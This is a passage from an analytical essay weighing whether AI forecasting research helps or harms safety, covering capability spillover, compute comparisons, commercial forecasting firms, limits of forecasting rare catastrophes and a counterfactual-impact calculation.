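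Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers whether such work could speed up AI in general. Some tools, such as automated negotiators, seem peripheral to AI progress. They could speed it up by attracting investment to AI, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Other tools could have a larger effect, because automating research in one field may help automate it in others. For these, Forethought suggests comparing the benefit of having the tool earlier with the value of the preparation time lost if advanced AI also arrives earlier.

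Forethought does not say which group forecasting belongs to. It probably depends on the project, since statistical correction is clearly peripheral but a better research agent is not.

### Which forecasting projects to choose

Lukas Finnveden gives more specific criteria in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He wants AI to become better at understanding the world relative to its ability to build new technology. Understanding includes forecasting, geopolitical strategy and policy development, while building includes programming, AI research and biological research. He suspects, but isn't confident, that this would be safer, because new technologies can cause accidents or help people do harm, and better understanding might prevent some of both.

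The distinction between understanding and building is useful only if researchers can improve the first without improving the second just as much. Finnveden thinks this may be possible because engineers usually get clearer feedback, can rely more on precise mathematical models and can divide their work into specialised parts. Someone forecasting a war has to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. Methods that help with this may do little for a chip designer. But executives and research directors also have to combine messy evidence, so the benefits would probably extend well beyond forecasting.

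Finnveden also looks for improvements that will last. Methods that can exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise, an observation computer scientists call "the bitter lesson". Work can also become irrelevant because a richer company does it better. He advises against building better general agents or finding ways to train models on synthetic data, because companies already have strong reasons to do both. He favours forecasting benchmarks and systems that automatically write forecasting questions and determine their outcomes.

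These criteria partly conflict with Zou and colleagues' advice to engineer systems around existing models. Carefully written instructions for a fixed model have little spillover, but a better model may soon make them unnecessary. Metaculus estimates that a good system improves forecasts only about as much as nine months of progress in models. Automatic question writing is likely to stay useful longer because it can supply training data for each new model, but that also makes it more likely to affect general capabilities. A safety team may therefore have to choose between lasting improvements and low spillover.

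Forethought is less worried about improvements that soon become obsolete. It argues that they can still be worth making if they come during a critical period or help researchers produce useful data more quickly. A forecasting system that was ahead of ordinary models for only nine months would be worthwhile if a major crisis happened in that time.

### What the compute comparison leaves out

The computing used in published forecasting research is tiny by the standards of AI companies. OpenForecaster's final training run took about 1,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the run needed no more than about

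1,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations.

Training Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶.

| Training | Operations | Share of the Grok 4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster, final run | At most 3.6 × 10²¹ | 0.0007% |
| OpenForecaster, with preliminary experiments | At most 7.2 × 10²² | 0.014% |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

The final run used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If projects advanced capabilities only through the compute they used, the spillover from a project like this would be too small to matter.

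But a small team's compute can understate its influence, because a large company can use the team's method on a much larger scale. Chandak and colleagues released their dataset and code. *Curating the Future* also reports that training directly on their generated questions made the model worse, and that the questions became useful only after careful selection and editing. A company that reads the paper can avoid repeating the failed experiments. If it used 0.1% of a compute budget the size of Grok 4's on the method, that would be about 140 times the compute of OpenForecaster's final run.

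Commercial developers already build on published forecasting research. In its guest post for Thinking Machines, Mantic notes that the two stages of its system, research followed by prediction, appear in the work of Halawi, Zou and their colleagues. Its method for generating training questions is similar to published ones, including that of Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label* (2026), which describes how to use the outcomes of events as rewards in reinforcement learning.

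In these examples, forecasting research helped other people forecast. Safety researchers worry about a different spillover, in which an AI company uses the research to improve a general model. Much of OpenForecaster's method would be familiar to such a company, since the training algorithm and the Brier reward came from earlier work. The parts specific to news questions might save the company some weeks of experiments, but that is a guess, and the saving would matter only if training on forecasts improved general abilities.

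### Who already trains models to forecast

Several start-ups already train models to forecast, including Mantic, Eternis and Lightning Rod Labs. Lightning Rod researchers and academic colleagues developed the model in *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Lee and colleagues note that the model made money in simulated trading by betting when its probabilities were far enough above the market's.

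It is less clear whether the leading AI companies do the same. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that, to its knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 for forecasting, though an outside company can't be sure of this. Two Google DeepMind researchers advised Lee and colleagues on their paper, which calls for large-scale training on forecasts, so people at a leading company at least know about the idea. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the large companies will eventually copy the start-ups' forecasting features, though they could do so with better searches and instructions instead of new training.

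Trading firms have an interest in forecasting. Greg Jensen, an investment chief at the hedge fund Bridgewater, has been considering how to use machine learning in investing since 2012, according to Fortune (2024). The firm set up its AI division in 2023. The forecasting system that Alur and colleagues built there uses existing models, but Bridgewater has also trained a model to identify which financial documents are relevant to investors. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* reports that this model was 84.7% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the best general model tested. The project shows that a trading firm will train a model when it expects to gain from doing so, although this model selects documents and does not forecast.

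Prediction-market companies seem to use AI mainly for purposes other than forecasting. The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* describes a tool based on Anthropic's Claude that looks for ambiguous wording in Kalshi's contracts and helps staff check outcomes. This is not evidence that Kalshi trains models to forecast.

The possible profits are large. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. These are unusual successes, and people who lose money have less reason to publicise it. In a more systematic test, Arcada Labs gave six leading general models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days. La Nación's *Los traders de IA ya están probando los mercados de predicción* reports that each lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi. But if general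 models lose money while specialised systems make it, traders have even more reason to build or train specialised ones.

Safety researchers can't prevent machines from becoming good forecasters by avoiding the subject. Companies are already improving general models, and Hindustan Times attributes much of the progress in forecasting to this. Start-ups would also keep selling forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky as saying that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy them.

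Restraint by safety teams could still affect how soon AI companies train general models on forecasting. If a safety team showed that training on news questions also made a model better at programming, companies that had ignored forecasting would have a good reason to try it. A hedge fund that made the same discovery would have a reason to keep it secret, since its competitors could use it too. Open research by safety teams could therefore spread a method faster than a much larger private project would.

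### What better forecasts would do for safety

Zou and colleagues expected automated forecasts to help legislatures, regulators, company managers and leaders in a crisis. Forecasts could help settle factual disagreements about policy, and fewer conflicts would reduce the pressure on governments to turn AI into weapons.

A forecast could prevent a war only if it addressed the question leaders face, it was accurate, the leaders believed it, and they made a better decision because of it. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, forecasts would help in only about one crisis in 16. Hatch argues in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that excitement about machine forecasters is greater than the measurements so far justify. He works for Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, but his point applies even more strongly to safety, because researchers have measured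 accuracy many times, while the evidence that machine forecasts improve leaders' decisions is largely anecdotal.

Governments could also consult human superforecasters, so an equally accurate machine would help mostly by being faster and cheaper. Astral Codex Ten estimates that putting a question to a team of superforecasters might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. FutureSearch's system answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days, so a team that needed weeks would have been too late. A machine could have produced new forecasts after every message from Moscow, although much of the important information was secret.

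It is uncertain whether leaders would listen to AI forecasts. Mantic has worked for the British government, Hürriyet Daily News reports, so at least one government is interested. But Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has not given up on a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, even though two systems he asked put the chance of agreement at 1% and 2.2%. He thinks the question is too unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. That may be a good reason, but a president could use it to dismiss forecasts about almost any unprecedented crisis.

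Alexander nevertheless calls this kind of AI "a straight win". Zou and colleagues were more worried about its side effects, especially for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says 0% can expect 0.0100. The 0.0001 difference equals the penalty for giving a fair coin a 51% chance of landing heads. Saying 0% could be a terrible mistake if the disaster is nuclear war, but it would hardly affect the forecaster's ranking.

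Adding more questions would not easily solve this problem. An event with a 0.1% chance each year happens about once in a thousand years, so nobody could wait long enough to check forecasts of it. Zou and colleagues cite the risk scholar Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who point out that no one knows how to run a forecasting tournament for such small probabilities. A system's good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges the risks that matter most for human survival.

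Questions nobody has asked may matter even more. People may act as if a danger has a one-in-ten-million chance because they have never thought of it, while a few specialists would put it at one in ten. Zou and colleagues argue that pointing out such a danger is far more valuable than changing the estimated probability of a familiar one by a few percentage points. AI could help with this too, since the newest systems can write their own questions. But most of the training and tests reward good answers, not finding questions that everyone else has missed.

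Forecasts can also make decisions worse if they encourage leaders to wait, or if they increase leaders' confidence more than their knowledge. Overconfident leaders may take greater risks.

Lee and colleagues add that a forecast can change the event it describes. If a trusted system predicts a recession, investors may sell and help cause one. A public forecast of war might lead two countries to mobilise their armies. People could also manipulate a forecast by publishing misleading articles for the system to find, and an opponent might use this to give a government false reassurance at a chosen moment.

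The effect on safety also depends on who has the best forecasts. Forethought suggests that a system with a strong record could give opposing sides similar expectations, which might help them reach an agreement. Both sides would have to see and trust the same forecasts. Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. He also expects AI to dominate prediction markets, leaving little chance of profit for ordinary investors who lack expensive tools.

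### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual impact of a project is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Let B be the total safety benefit of a forecasting advance and S the total harm from its spillover. If b and s are the shares of each that would have happened anyway, the project's net effect is

B × (1 − b) − S × (1 − s).

Nobody knows these values, but a made-up example shows how much the answer depends on them. Suppose one team uses an existing model to build a crisis-forecasting tool for a foreign ministry, and another publishes a method for training models on news events. For simplicity, assume each advance has a total benefit of 100 units and a total harm of 40.

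| | Tool for a foreign ministry | Published training method |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 100 | 100 |
| Share of benefit that would have happened anyway | 70% | 95% |
| Benefit caused by the project | 30 | 5 |
| Total harm from spillover | 40 | 40 |
| Share of harm that would have happened anyway | 95% | 70% |
| Harm caused by the project | 2 | 12 |
| Net effect | +28 | −7 |

The ministry would have waited much longer for its tool without the project, but AI companies would have made nearly all the same general progress. By contrast, start-ups would soon have produced similar forecasts without the training method, but AI companies would not have trained their general models on news events for some time.

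The claim that companies will advance AI anyway is therefore not enough to justify forecasting research, because companies may also provide the forecasts anyway. If 90% of both the benefit and the harm in this example would have happened without the project, its net effect would be 10 − 4 = 6, which is positive only because the total benefit was larger than the total harm. To show that the counterfactual favours forecasting, its supporters need evidence that others would produce a larger share of the spillover than of the benefit.

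Such evidence is easier to find for some forecasts than for others. Hedge funds will pay to know whether the Strait of Hormuz will reopen, because the answer affects the price of oil. They have less reason to pay for a forecast of how a rival government would respond to a private diplomatic offer, or for making a tool that officials trust. Forethought recommends concentrating on applications like these last two, which markets do not adequately reward.

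Most advances that would have happened without a project would have happened later, so the comparison depends partly on how much sooner the project makes them happen. Suppose a project brings useful crisis forecasts forward by six months and advanced AI forward by one day. The project is worthwhile unless losing a day of preparation for advanced AI does more than about 180 times as much harm as a day of better forecasts does good. If the project brings advanced AI forward by a week, the threshold falls to about 26 times.

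People who agree about how much a project would speed up AI can therefore still disagree about whether to do it. Someone who thinks each day of preparation noticeably reduces the risk of extinction might reject even the project that shortens preparation by one day, while someone who expects a war between nuclear powers in the next few years might accept the one that shortens it by a week. Forethought expects that doing without such tools will become more harmful as AI takes on more of the world's important work.
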